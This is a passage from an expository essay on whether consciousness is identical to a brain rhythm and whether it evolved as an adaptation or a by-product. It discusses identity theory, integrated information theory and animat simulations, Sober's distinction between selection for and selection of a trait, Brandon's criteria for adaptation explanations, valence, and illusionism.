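It is also unclear whether a brain rhythm's effects come only from the timing of cells' activity or also from the fields that activity produces. On the pulsed inhibition account, cells silence their neighbours ten times a second, and this affects what signals get through. The wave recorded on the scalp is a by-product of those pauses. Miller and Pockett think that the electric or electromagnetic fields also act on cells. If they are wrong, the timing might matter a great deal while the field that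 an EEG records has no effect.

### Rhythms in other animals

Adrian and Matthews recorded a rhythm of about ten cycles a second from the visual part of a water beetle's nervous system. It was stronger in the dark than in the light, much as the human alpha rhythm is stronger when the eyes are closed. Other researchers have since reported similar rhythms in codfish, goldfish, toads and chickens, and the codfish rhythm also grew stronger in darkness. Jensen and Bonnefond think alpha may do some general job in many species, though they caution that these animal rhythms may not be equivalent to ours.

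The evidence that a brain rhythm has a function is better in fruit flies. Grabowska and colleagues (2020) recorded from a central part of the fly's brain while flies looked at visual objects. When a fly attended to an object, the fly's beta rhythm (20 to 30 cycles a second) became stronger and synchronized with that object. Activating a reward circuit could also redirect the fly's attention to an object it had been ignoring. Beta rhythms accompany attention in people too, so the researchers suggest that the rhythm has kept the same function in very different animals.

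Attention would be a good reason for selection to favour such a rhythm. A fly that can respond to one object and ignore the rest will do better than one that responds to everything at once. But choosing what to respond to is a use of information, and the recordings don't show whether the fly experiences the object it chooses.

Bees and octopuses also have brain rhythms similar to ours. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Either these rhythms are at least that old, or they evolved more than once. Both would make sense if rhythms help run almost any kind of nervous system.

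Godfrey-Smith's jellyfish-like animals, which have simple rhythms but probably no experience, cause more trouble for an identity claim. Someone could answer that jellyfish do feel something or, more plausibly, that only certain rhythms are experiences. But the alpha band doesn't pick out the right ones. If every alpha rhythm were an experience, the water beetle's would be one, and so would the frontal alpha rhythm of a patient on propofol.

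Finding rhythms in so many animals also doesn't prove that selection favoured them. In the 1970s, researchers built a computer model of two groups of cells, one inhibiting the other, that produced a rhythm in the alpha range when they fed it pulses at random times. The model's inhibition lasted unrealistically long, but later models have produced alpha rhythms with more realistic cells. Some rhythms may therefore appear whenever cells are connected in this way, and selection may have favoured the connections for other reasons.

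## Does saying "consciousness is a rhythm" dodge the question?

The alpha rhythm matches experience too poorly to be experience, and gamma does not match it much better. But suppose neuroscientists found a rhythm that occurred when, and only when, somebody had an experience, and concluded that experience is that rhythm. Anyone who had asked what consciousness is for, as Dawkins did, might complain that the neuroscientists had answered a different question.

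People who complain about this can mean three things:

- The neuroscientists have described a mechanism without saying what it is for.
- They have not explained why that rhythm feels like anything.
- Something else might have done the rhythm's work without any feeling, so the rhythm's usefulness doesn't explain why we feel.

An answer to one of these complaints may leave the others untouched.

### A mechanism without a purpose

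Mechanism and adaptive value are separate items on Tinbergen's list, so identifying consciousness with a brain rhythm doesn't explain its purpose. That is a weak objection, because we can still look for the purpose in what the rhythm does. A doctor who says that fever is a rise in body temperature set off by the brain hasn't told us what fever is for. But if the extra heat helps the body fight infection, so does fever, and we don't need a separate account of what fever does in addition to the heat.

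An identity theorist can treat experience in the same way. If experience is a rhythm, whatever explains why animals have the rhythm also explains why they have experience. The philosopher Thomas Polger, who wrote about zombies with Flanagan, defends identity theory. His *Manuscripts and Conference Papers*, a web page of abstracts, describes an article meant to help researchers study the evolution of consciousness without worrying that it is "unduly mysterious". If experience is part of how the brain works, biologists can study its history as they would that of any other part of the body.

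So a full evolutionary explanation requires both an identity claim and an account of what the rhythm did for the animals that had it.

### Why would a rhythm feel like anything?

The philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart developed the modern form of identity theory in the 1950s. The usual example is that pain is the firing of thin nerve fibres called C-fibres, though the real biology of pain is more complicated. According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), the early identity theorists thought this was no stranger than the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge or that water is H2O. They also thought that all these identities were true but could have been false.

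Saul Kripke disagreed. He argued that if water is H2O, nothing could have been water without being H2O. Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could have occurred without the other. Yet it seems there could have been pain without C-fibres, or firing C-fibres without pain. Kripke thought identity theorists could not explain this impression away, and concluded that the identities they proposed must be false.

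Joseph Levine drew a weaker conclusion from the same impression in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), arguing that the identities might be true but that they leave "a significant explanatory gap". Papineau, in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, illustrates Levine's point with pain. Even with good evidence that pain is the firing of C-fibres, we would still want to know why the firing feels the way it does, rather than like something else or like nothing. By contrast, nobody who has learned that water is H2O asks why there is water wherever there is H2O.

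Brain rhythms raise the same question. If seeing red is one pattern of waves and seeing green is another, we can ask why it isn't the other way round, or why these waves involve any experience at all when waves on a pond don't. This is Chalmers's hard problem, and measuring the waves more precisely doesn't seem to help with it.

### Do identities need explaining?

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known reply in 1999. They imagine a distant future in which some historians study Mark Twain and others study Samuel Clemens. A Clemens scholar reads a list of the events in Twain's life and is astonished that they exactly match those in Clemens's. They match because Twain was Clemens. We can ask how anyone knows this, or why Clemens used another name, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens.

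Likewise, if pain is the firing of C-fibres, there is nothing to explain about why the two go together, because they are one thing. Papineau agrees that identities need no explaining, and in *Why Are Mind-Brain Identities Peculiar?* he rejects the usual accounts of what is odd about mind-brain identities, including Kripke's and Levine's. In his 2002 book *Thinking about Consciousness*, he argued that we keep asking for an explanation because we never quite believe the identity. We still picture the pain as something extra that the nerve fibres give off, and wonder why they give it off. Even a convinced identity theorist may feel this way, just as two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we have measured them.

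This shows that a true identity needs no further explanation, but not that any particular identity is true. The feeling that something is missing might persist because the explanation is incomplete.

The reply also limits what the identity can explain. McGinn points out in *Against Identity Theories* that plain identity statements such as "Clark Kent is Superman" are "not explanatory". They stay true when reversed, and they don't tell us the nature of anything. If "experience is a rhythm" is a statement of this kind, we don't have to explain it, but we also can't use it to explain experience.

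### Why we believe that water is H2O

Chemists accepted that water is H2O because this helped them explain how water behaves, not merely because identities need no explaining. An H2O molecule is bent, and its electric charge is spread unevenly, so the molecules cling to one another. This keeps water liquid at room temperature, when most substances with such light molecules are gases. The uneven charge also lets water molecules pull apart the charged particles in salt, which is why salt dissolves in water.

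Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that if physical facts fully explain something, we should be able to work it out from those facts without any more evidence. By "water" we mean roughly the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and lakes, so someone who understood the word and knew how all the world's particles were arranged could work out that water is H2O. But someone who understood the word "pain" and knew everything about a brain rhythm apparently couldn't work out that the rhythm hurts. They conclude that the rhythm doesn't explain the pain.

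Block and Stalnaker deny that we can deduce even the facts about water from the physical facts alone, since chemists also rely on general principles such as preferring simpler theories. Polger agrees in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*. If they are right, not being able to deduce experience from the physical facts is not a problem unique to experience.

We still need a reason to accept that consciousness is a rhythm. Block's test is whether accepting the identity lets us explain things we otherwise couldn't, without losing any explanations or creating new puzzles. Suppose neuroscientists knew that burns start a certain rhythm and that the rhythm makes the hand pull back. If pain is that rhythm, we can also explain why burns hurt and why pain makes us pull our hands back.

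The philosopher Jaegwon Kim thought that in examples like this all the explanation comes from the neuroscience, and that the identity only lets us write "pain" where we had written "rhythm". A defender can answer that we had no right to make that substitution until we accepted the identity.

The claim that experience is an alpha rhythm does badly on Block's test. Unlike some identity claims, it would explain little about what we experience. It would also create the puzzle of why alpha weakens over the visual areas when there is something to see.

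Levine adds that the gap leaves us unable to tell exactly which identities are true. For example, cells that fire in step also produce a stronger electromagnetic field. If experience always accompanied both, one researcher could identify it with the timing and another, like Pockett, with the field, and no recording could show who was right. The two identities might need quite different accounts of how experience evolved.

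### Small balls and green balls

The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to distinguish two things we might mean when we say natural selection favoured a trait. *From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes the toy as a stack of four platforms whose holes are widest at the top and narrowest at the bottom. Balls of different sizes and colours start at the top. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and these all happen to be green. They fell because they were small, and their colour had nothing to do with it.

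Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says that there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason. In the toy, there is selection for smallness but only selection of greenness. In the evolution of the heart, there was selection for pumping blood but only selection of thumping.

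Luque points out that the toy is misleading in one way, because it works by holding some balls back. On an island with plenty of food, birds with a faster metabolism could come to outnumber the others even if every bird lived to breed, and that would still be selection for fast metabolism.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection can't distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, answers that the traits can differ in what they cause. Someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which was responsible by trying each without the other. Similarly, if a toy lets only small balls fall through and all its small balls are green, a small red ball would still fall through and a large green one would stay at the top.

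Even if biologists proved that there was selection for a certain rhythm, and that all the animals with the rhythm have experience and no others do, they would not have shown that there was selection for experience, because experience might be like the greenness of the balls.

If experience is the rhythm, this doubt disappears. Suppose the holes in the toy are an inch wide. The toy selects for balls less than an inch across, and also for balls less than 2.54 centimetres across. These are the same size in different units, so it makes no sense to ask which one mattered. Likewise, if "experience" and "the rhythm" are two names for one property, selection for the rhythm was selection for experience.

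If consciousness is a rhythm, and not just correlated with one, then a biologist's account of why the rhythm evolved also explains why experience evolved. This is the best reply to anyone who thinks identity claims are empty.

### A useful rhythm and a hum

To get an evolutionary explanation, we also need to know whether the rhythm did anything useful or was only a side effect, like the hum of an old computer. The table sets out the possibilities.

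| | Experience is the rhythm | The rhythm produces experience |
|---|---|---|
| The rhythm does useful work | There was selection for experience | Experience is a by-product, unless it has useful effects of its own |
| The rhythm is only a hum | Experience is a by-product of whatever causes the hum | Experience is a by-product of a by-product, unless it has useful effects of its own |

For example, suppose the fruit fly's beta rhythm spread because it helped flies pay attention. If a fly's experience were that rhythm, experience would have spread for the same reason.

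If the rhythm is only a byproduct of how nerve cells are connected, and experience is that rhythm, a biologist could still explain why we have experience, even though it would have no function. The connections evolved for other reasons, and cells connected that way produce the rhythm.

Even if experience were useless, it would still have effects, as greenness does when it reflects light. On this view, experience is a movement of charged particles, so identity theorists can accept that it is useless without accepting epiphenomenalism. Flanagan and Polger also separate the two ideas in a paper that *Manuscripts and Conference Papers* summarizes. They consider that some kinds of experience, such as dreams, may not be adaptations, and argue that this threatens the view that consciousness has effects less than people have supposed.

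Even if the rhythm was useful, experience might not have been. A rhythm has many properties, including its timing, its speed and the field it produces. Suppose the pauses between bursts of firing helped the brain to quiet unneeded regions, but the field had no effect on the cells. Natural selection would then have favored the rhythm for its pauses, and experience, if it is the field, would be a by-product. Pockett can reply that fields do act on nerve cells, but would have to show that these effects helped animals to survive and breed.

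Saying that experience is "a rhythm" is therefore too vague to explain why experience evolved. The identity theorist has to say which of the rhythm's properties is experience, and biologists then have to find out whether that property affected survival or reproduction.

### Could something else have done the job?

The philosopher Philip Goff makes the third complaint in Scientific American's *Understanding Consciousness Goes Beyond Exploring Brain Chemistry*. Like the writers on zombies, he thinks an unconscious mechanism could produce any useful behaviour. He concludes that if physics settles what brains do, it is a deep mystery why consciousness evolved.

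Goff thinks that conscious organisms might instead behave in ways that physics alone could never produce. If so, neuroscientists should find brain processes that nobody could predict from chemistry, and he thinks we know too little about the brain to rule them out. Like Kent's similar idea, this is something we could test, but so far there is no good evidence for it.

We don't need to go that far, because hearts have a function even though machines can pump blood. But Goff is partly right, because Sober's definition compares a trait only with the alternatives present in the population. Selection might explain why animals with the rhythm replaced animals without it, but not why animals evolved the rhythm instead of an unfelt mechanism that never appeared. If the unfelt mechanism was possible and mutations happened to supply the rhythm, we have feelings partly by luck.

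How lucky we were to evolve consciousness depends on how narrowly we define the process it is identical to. On a functionalist view, any mechanism that worked the same way would also have involved experience. But if experience is one rhythm in one kind of cell, many other mechanisms might have done the same job without it.

Philosophers have objected to identifying a type of experience with a single type of brain state since the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam argued that creatures with very different nervous systems could all feel pain. Flanagan and Polger call it "chauvinistic" to insist that only a nervous system like ours could have experiences like ours. Pockett answers that we have no good reason to think that snails feel pain as we do, or feel anything. "Pain" also covers many different sensations, so we should expect them to match different brain states. Pockett thinks the only believable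 neural identity theory identifies each particular experience with a particular brain state, without claiming that one type of experience is always one type of brain state.

This retreat creates a problem for an evolutionary explanation. Selection can favour a trait only if parents and offspring share it, and a single brain state occurring at one moment is not such a trait. So the identity theorist needs types that are at least common to related animals. Polger and the philosopher Larry Shapiro think this is possible, because one type of experience can be one type of brain state even though brains vary considerably, much as hearts vary and are still hearts.

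### Creatures with integrated brains

Integrated information theory combines an identity claim with an account of evolution. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) hold that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within a system. A conscious system is integrated, meaning its parts affect one another so much that dividing it in two would lose something. Tononi and Koch measure integration with a quantity called phi (Φ).

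Two switches can show roughly how this works. Suppose that at every step each switch moves to the position the other one just had. If we know both positions now, we know both positions at the next step, which is two yes-or-no facts, or 2 bits of information. But knowing only one switch's position now doesn't help us predict its next position. So the whole carries 2 bits, the separate parts carry none, and the difference is 2 bits. If each switch stayed where it was instead, the whole would still carry 2 bits, but each part would carry 1 bit, so the difference would be 0.

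Tononi and Koch do not try to explain why integration feels like something, a question they compare to asking why our universe obeys the laws of quantum mechanics. But they do offer reasons for accepting the identity. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, has 69 billion of our 86 billion nerve cells, yet people who lose nearly all of it do not complain of being less conscious. Tononi and Koch explain this by saying that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it is poorly integrated.

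They say that the theory takes "no position on the function of experience", just as physics doesn't assign a function to mass. They also say that it can account for why consciousness evolved, since well-integrated brains deal better with complicated environments. These statements are compatible, because a biologist can explain why elephants are heavy without physics assigning a function to mass.

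Their evidence comes from simulated creatures called animats. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (2011), Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, let animats evolve over thousands of generations to find their way through a maze. As the animats improved, their brains became more integrated. Simpler measures of how much information they processed also rose, though integration seemed to be the better measure when the task required memory. The simulation selected for finding the way, and the correlation doesn't show whether integration was like smallness or like greenness.

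Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, provides a better test. These animats had to catch falling blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Their brains had at most eight parts, which began unconnected. After 60,000 generations, 13 of the 50 populations had perfect scores. Six of the 13 had evolved brains with feedback loops. In the other seven, signals went only from the sensors towards the motors, which gives a brain a Φ of zero. So animats with and without the integration that Tononi and Koch identify with experience could do the task equally well.

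In this simple world there was no sign that integration helped. In a harder one, where animats had to catch blocks of two sizes and avoid blocks of two others, they needed more memory and evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis says that a one-way network could in principle perform any task if it had enough parts and time, but a feedback loop can remember with fewer parts, which matters when parts are scarce. If loops made the animats do better in the harder world, there was selection for loops, and therefore for experience if integration is also experience.

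The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the 2011 study used an earlier definition of Φ. Suppose one switch follows a random signal from outside and a second switch copies the first. Their Φ is 1 bit on the definition Edlund and colleagues used, but zero on the later one because the second switch doesn't affect the first. So the Φ that rose in the maze study was not exactly the Φ that Tononi and Koch identified with experience in 2014.

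The second weakness is that nobody can calculate Φ for a real animal, because researchers would have to compare every way of dividing up its nervous system. Ten parts can be divided in 115,975 ways, and the 302 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* can be divided in about 4.8 × 10⁴⁵⁷ ways.

Tononi and Koch accept that a digital computer could behave just as we do and experience next to nothing. On their theory, then, natural selection favoured experience because integrated brains could produce the behaviour with fewer resources, not because the behaviour required experience. This could well be true, since animals have to grow and feed every nerve cell they use, but it depends on the resources brains need, which the animat experiments model only crudely.

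### Schwitzgebel on needing a living brain

Godfrey-Smith's view that brain rhythms are part of the explanation of consciousness is a form of biological naturalism. Biological naturalists think that consciousness needs something that living bodies have and computers lack. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (June 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of this view and raises a difficulty for each. He doesn't rule out either version, but thinks that its supporters have to argue for it.

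On one version, computers can't match some broad ability that consciousness requires. Supporters have to show that the ability is necessary and that ordinary computers could never have it. Schwitzgebel thinks the leading candidates, such as a global workspace or self-monitoring, look like things a computer could have. If frogs are conscious, supporters would also have to hold that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog. Schwitzgebel admits that computers are not yet good at moving around in a complicated world, but they are improving. He places Godfrey-Smith in this group, so Godfrey-Smith would need to identify something brains do with physical rhythms that a program could not do another way.

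On the other version, a computer that matched a frog or a person in every broad respect would still not be conscious. Schwitzgebel's first objection is that intelligent behaviour has probably evolved many times in the universe, in creatures made of very different materials, and it would be a strange coincidence if only those made like us were conscious. This is a serious problem for identifying experience with a rhythm of 8 to 13 cycles a second, since an alien brain might run at different speeds.

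He also objects that this version would leave consciousness without an important psychological role. If two beings could both learn, talk, cooperate and give up small gains now for long-term goals while only one of them was conscious, consciousness would seem to have little to do with these abilities.

If that were right, it would be hard to see why natural selection would have favoured consciousness. But the conclusion doesn't follow, just as artificial hearts don't show that real hearts do nothing. One of Albantakis's animats uses a loop to remember and another manages without one, but the loop still does something in the first. The objection gives more reason to expect consciousness in creatures unlike us than to doubt that it evolved to do something in us.

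Schwitzgebel's two beings are also alike only in their broad abilities, so they might differ in the finer internal details that Godfrey-Smith thinks matter.

### When an identity claim is an evasion

Anyone who answers "why did consciousness evolve?" with only "because it is a rhythm" has dodged the question. Llinás avoids this by adding that minds evolved to help moving animals predict what would happen next. Tononi and Koch avoid it with their argument about complicated environments. Pockett's theory is more open to this criticism, because saying that electromagnetic fields affect nerve cells doesn't explain why animals with the right fields left more offspring.

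Even with a good evolutionary account, none of these theorists has yet shown that the identity they propose explains enough to be worth accepting. Until one does, it is fair to complain that we don't know why the rhythm, field or structure should feel like anything. If one succeeded, some people would probably still feel that there was a gap, but that feeling alone would not justify rejecting the identity.

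An identity theorist can claim that experience is how our ancestors' brains did the job, and that these ancestors did better than the rivals they actually had. The objection that something else could have done the job is fair only against the stronger claim that experience was the only way to do it.

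## What would show that consciousness is an adaptation and not a by-product?

Suppose experience really is how our ancestors' brains did some job, and those ancestors left more descendants than their rivals. This is a claim about history, and biologists have standards for such claims. In 1990 the philosopher of biology Robert Brandon listed five things that a complete explanation of an adaptation should include:

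- **Selection:** evidence that natural selection actually occurred.
- **Ecological reason:** what it was about the surroundings that made organisms with the trait do better.
- **Heritability:** evidence that offspring resemble their parents in the trait.
- **Population structure:** enough information about migration, interbreeding, mutation and population size to show that these did not cancel out selection.
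- **Trait polarity:** evidence that the trait came after the form it replaced.

### Grass on mine waste

Brandon applied his conditions to plants that grow around old mines, an example that Yuichi Amitani retells in *Do New Evolutionary Studies of Consciousness Face Similar Methodological Problems* (Amitani, 2022). Heavy metals in the soil stunt or kill most plants, but some tolerate them. Researchers found that non-tolerant plants could die at nearly ten times the rate of tolerant ones.

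Selection this strong works quickly. Suppose tolerant and ordinary plants start in equal numbers, and 5% of the tolerant ones and 50% of the ordinary ones die before setting seed. Tolerant plants would then make up about two thirds of the survivors. If their seedlings inherit the tolerance, their share will reach 96% after five generations. If the seedlings don't inherit it, the deaths will have no lasting effect, which is why Brandon asks about heritability. Experiments showed that the plants do pass on their tolerance.

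Pollen from ordinary plants nearby could also have undone the change. But in vernal grass the tolerant and ordinary plants flower at different times, so they rarely interbreed. Most of the pollution is recent, so the tolerant plants must have descended from plants without tolerance. Researchers knew little about the genes involved when Brandon wrote, but the explanation largely met all five conditions.

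### The first animals that could see shapes

Amitani then applies the conditions to an account of consciousness by Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who list features of the nervous system that they think accompany experience. One is that the brain keeps a map of what the senses pick up. When we look at a bicycle, the pedals fall between the wheels in the image inside the eye, and the cells that carry the signals onwards largely preserve this arrangement.

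Feinberg and Mallatt think that such maps, and experience along with them, first appeared in early vertebrates about 540 million years ago. The lancelet, a small living relative of the vertebrates, has eyes too small to form an image. The eyes of *Haikouella*, a fish-like animal known from fossils, were also too small, at a fifth of a millimetre across, while those of early vertebrates measured a millimetre or more. Feinberg and Mallatt suggest that predators and prey drove each other to evolve better sight, because an animal that could make out shapes was more likely to find food and escape predators.

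This account gives a plausible ecological reason and good evidence about which form came first. But nobody knows how much the early animals varied in these features, how many of each kind survived, or how their populations mixed. Amitani thinks the account does better than Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom's explanation of human language, partly because we can compare vertebrates with lancelets, whereas no other living species has a language like ours.

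Heritability raises a problem for both. Biologists measure it as the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences:

h² = V<sub>g</sub> / V

Heritability is the fraction V<sub>g</sub>/V, where V is the total variation in a trait and V<sub>g</sub> is the part due to genes. If every member of a population has the trait, both numbers are 0 and the fraction is undefined. So we cannot learn whether having experience is heritable by studying a population in which every animal has it. We would need to know about a population in which some animals had experience and others did not, and any such population may have died out half a billion years ago.

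Even perfect evidence about these animals would mainly concern eyes and maps. It would show that seeing shapes was an advantage, but we would still have to connect seeing shapes with feeling something.

### Three difficulties

Mikhalevich describes three difficulties that make it hard to connect them.

People tend to assume that a trait must be an adaptation. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, for instance, assumes by default that living things are as they are because it is, or once was, an advantage. Mikhalevich accepts that we can sometimes presume this, since a trait that is complex and takes a lot of resources to maintain probably does something, even if we don't know what. But she sees no independent evidence yet that consciousness is complex or takes a lot of resources. We may think it complex only because we value it, or because the debates about it are complicated.

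The claim that experience is a by-product of another trait also needs evidence. Anyone who makes it has to explain why the other trait evolved and why the two occur together, so a by-product explanation may require more than an adaptive one.

There is also no agreed way to tell which animals are conscious. Starting from a theory may settle the answer in advance, for example by requiring a cortex like a mammal's, but without a theory we have little reason to trust the signs we look for. In *The Mind-Evolution Problem*, the neurobiologist Gutfreund (2018) illustrates the problem of choosing signs without a theory. Someone who knew nothing about the physics of flight might see that pelicans have long wings and fly fast, take long wings as the sign of a fast flyer, and wrongly conclude that falcons are slow.

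Mikhalevich adds that the problem is circular. If we knew what consciousness was for, we could look for it in the ways of life that should produce it. But to find out what it is for, we need to compare animals that have it with animals that don't. Anil Seth is optimistic because physicists faced a similar problem with temperature. They improved their thermometers and their idea of temperature together, without starting from a finished theory of heat.

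Biologists have to decide what counts as one trait. If we defined flight by how a bird's body works, bats and bees would not count as flying. Similarly, if we defined consciousness by the structures found in human brains, we would rule out animals that might have it in another form.

A brain rhythm might be part of consciousness itself, or it might be only the way some animals produce experience, as feathers are only one way to fly. Mikhalevich thinks a pattern of activity is a more plausible part of consciousness than a structure such as the cortex, because very different brains can share a pattern. But some conscious animals might lack the pattern, and then it would be a mistake to include it in the definition.

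### Did selection favour feeling or valence?

Mikhalevich uses valence to show that evolutionary explanations depend on what we count as one trait. Biologists might prove that valence evolved because it helped animals choose between competing needs. That would show that experience evolved for the same reason only if valence and experience count as one trait.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers distinguishes two views of valence. On one, the goodness or badness of a state is a felt quality, so valence is always conscious. On the other, valence is information about how good or bad something is for the animal, which the animal could have without feeling anything.

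Mikhalevich argues that even if valence is always felt, selection for valence need not have been selection for feeling. She imagines that every bird's feathers are blue because of some quirk in how feathers grow. Wings of another colour would work just as well, so blueness would not be part of what selection favoured. To show that feeling is not a by-product like the blueness, we would have to show that valence does its job partly because it is felt. Harnad demanded something close to this when he asked whether an injured animal would rest its leg just as well without the pain.

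If valence is information, then experience and valence are two things, and the answer depends on how they are connected:

- If valence causes experience, experience looks like a by-product.
- If experience makes valence possible, selection could have favoured experience for what valence does.
- If each contributes separately to decisions, selection could have favoured both.
- If experience began as a by-product of valence, it might later have become useful in making decisions. This requires experience to have effects.

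The evidence from animals is hard to interpret. Some sea slugs and their relatives have a circuit that marks what they sense as rewarding or unpleasant and steers them towards or away from it. Feinberg and Mallatt suspect that the circuit has too few nerve cells to produce feelings. But if this marking, called valence, is always felt, the number of cells doesn't matter. Even bacteria might then feel something, if moving towards food and away from poison is a reliable sign of valence.

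Human evidence is no clearer. A bad mood can affect our judgement before we realise we are in one. This may be because valence can influence us without being felt, or because we felt the mood but didn't recognise it.

The philosopher Walter Veit identifies feeling with valence. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, he says that to feel bad is to be in a certain state of the system that coordinates an animal's actions, and that feeling is what it is like to be such a system "from the inside". If he is right, feeling is not a separate trait from valence, and selection for one was selection for the other. He doesn't think bacteria are conscious, so he has to say what separates valence from the simpler ways in which bacteria respond to good and bad conditions. He looks for animals with complicated bodies that trade one need off against another. Feeling may well begin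 there, but evidence that such trade-offs are useful doesn't show that they are felt.

### Experience as a by-product

The philosophers Zack Robinson, Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini argue in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* that we should take seriously the possibility that experience has no function of its own. They suggest it might arise whenever enough nerve cells are closely connected or a brain processes information powerfully enough. Selection would have favoured the processing, and experience would have been a by-product.

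They offer three tests for whether a trait is a by-product. The trait must not be so harmful that selection would have removed it. It must not have both an obvious benefit and a plausible way for selection to have produced it. It also helps if we have some idea what the trait is a by-product of. They think experience passes all three.

Their second test is weak because it can lead us to mistake our ignorance for evidence. Their own example of the eye shows this. The nerve fibres in our eyes run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which creates a blind spot. Biologists long thought this wiring was an unfortunate accident. Many now think it lets certain light-sensitive cells, which help control the pupil and the body clock, sit where they can catch enough light. So the wiring probably isn't a by-product, although the blind spot still is.

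*Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* also allows that conscious experience might be an accident that spread by luck, without being tied to anything useful. In that case it need not have spread to everybody, and some people might lack it without anyone noticing.

Evidence from epilepsy may count against these views. During some seizures, people who seem to have lost consciousness can keep driving or playing the piano but can't make important decisions or form new plans. This may be because decisions and plans need experience. But Robinson, Maley and Piccinini reply that the seizure might instead disrupt experience and planning separately. Huxley's case of the French sergeant has the same problem.

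The psychologists David Oakley and Peter Halligan also think that consciousness is a by-product and that the useful work goes on without it. Jerry Coyne finds the idea intriguing in *A new hypothesis about consciousness* (Why Evolution Is True, 2018), but asks why any of this work should "leak" into awareness. Calling consciousness a by-product doesn't answer his question, because we would still need to know why brains that do this work necessarily produce experience.

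#### Seeing through another animal's eyes

The philosopher Ted Everett has a more detailed proposal about what consciousness is a by-product of. In *Other Minds and the Origins of Consciousness*, Everett (2015) says that we are conscious when we can represent how things seem to us as well as the things themselves. People discover this difference when they learn to draw, because beginners tend to draw what they know about faces and have to learn to draw what they see.

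Everett imagines a cheetah that can work out what a gazelle sees, and so knows when it can safely creep closer. Wolves that hunt together benefit in the same way. People can also compare views. If you see a rectangle and I see a circle, and we each realise how the object looks to the other, we can work out that it is a cylinder.

According to Everett, selection favoured the ability to represent how things seem to others. The ability to examine how things seem to oneself arose as a by-product, and later became useful for checking our own beliefs and understanding our own feelings.

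This is a clear account of how a by-product could acquire a function, but Everett gives no evidence that such cheetahs ever existed or left more cubs. It also implies that an animal that never considers another's point of view is not conscious, even when it is hurt. If an injured fish does feel pain, Everett's account may explain how we came to reflect on our experiences, but not how we came to have them.

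#### Gutfreund's dilemma

Gutfreund considers four ways to fit consciousness into evolution and finds a problem with each.

1. Consciousness might be a tool, as wings are a tool for flying. But if nerve cells fully cause an animal's behaviour, there is nothing left for feelings to cause.
2. It might be useful in itself, as flying is. But an antelope that runs from a lion needs to run fast, and it's hard to see why it also needs to feel terrified.
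3. It might be identical with some activity of the brain. But selection acts on what the activity does, whether or not we can also describe it as an experience. Gutfreund concludes that consciousness then becomes "detached from any evolutionary theory".
4. It might be a by-product. But then we can remove it from the explanation without changing anything else.

The objection to identity is the weakest because, if the identity holds, biologists who explain how the brain activity evolved have also explained how terror evolved. But Gutfreund is right that their explanation would work just as well without the identity. So evidence about evolution can't show that the identity is true, and its defenders need some other argument.

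Gutfreund thinks we can't explain how consciousness evolved until we know how the brain gives rise to it. Researchers can still test when particular abilities evolved and what they were good for. But they can't yet turn the results into a history of experience without assuming which abilities involve experience.

### Why did we evolve to believe in experience?

Illusionists think that many of these problems come from a mistake about what has to be explained. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish deny that our experiences have private, indescribable qualities beyond what they do. They agree that people have pains, which make them cry out and look for help, but deny that a pain also has an inner painfulness that no account of its causes and effects could capture.

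In a commentary on Veit's work, Frankish argues that scientists can detect anything that affects behaviour and define it by its effects, but that such a definition leaves out whatever is essentially private. So, he writes, "Anything irreducibly subjective will slip the net of evolutionary explanation." He takes this as a reason to drop the private qualities and keep evolution.

Illusionists have to explain why we are so convinced that we have these qualities. Dennett compared consciousness to a computer's desktop, where we can drag a file into a folder without knowing anything about the electronics. Similarly, a brain may track its own state in simple terms, such as "this is bad", that leave out what the nerve cells are doing. When we try to say what the badness consists of, we find nothing more to report, so we conclude that it can't be put into words.

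Biologists can study the belief in indescribable experiences, because people who hold it talk and write about those experiences. But the belief could itself be a by-product of selection for a simple way of keeping track of ourselves.

The usual objection to illusionism is that if a pain seems to hurt, it does hurt. Illusionists answer that when a pain seems indescribable, the brain is making a judgement about its own state, and that judgement can be wrong. This reply is coherent but will convince few people who think they know their pains better than they know any theory.

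Veit agrees with much of this but wants to keep words such as "feeling". Biologists kept the word "life" after they gave up the idea of a vital force, and he thinks we can keep "feeling" and revise its meaning in the same way. Frankish worries that Veit sometimes writes as if animals act because of how valence feels, which would bring back the private qualities. Veit replies that the feeling is the state that controls the action, not an additional cause.

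### Did consciousness evolve three times?

The biologist Daichi Suzuki suspects that consciousness is a by-product of the way brains make predictions. He also thinks that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods separately evolved the kinds of brain that make it possible. Veit argues that this counts against the by-product view, since something useless is unlikely to have evolved three times.

Three separate origins would be good evidence that experience is not an accident. If one in ten groups with complicated brains acquired it by chance, the probability that all three did would be 1 in 1,000. But if experience always comes with such brains, we would expect to find it in all three even if it had no function.

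Octopuses and vertebrates evolved their camera-like eyes separately. Our eyes have a blind spot and the octopus's do not, so an eye of this kind doesn't need one. But the image is upside down in both, because a single lens turns it over, not because an upside-down image is useful. Experience might likewise have evolved more than once as a by-product of something useful.

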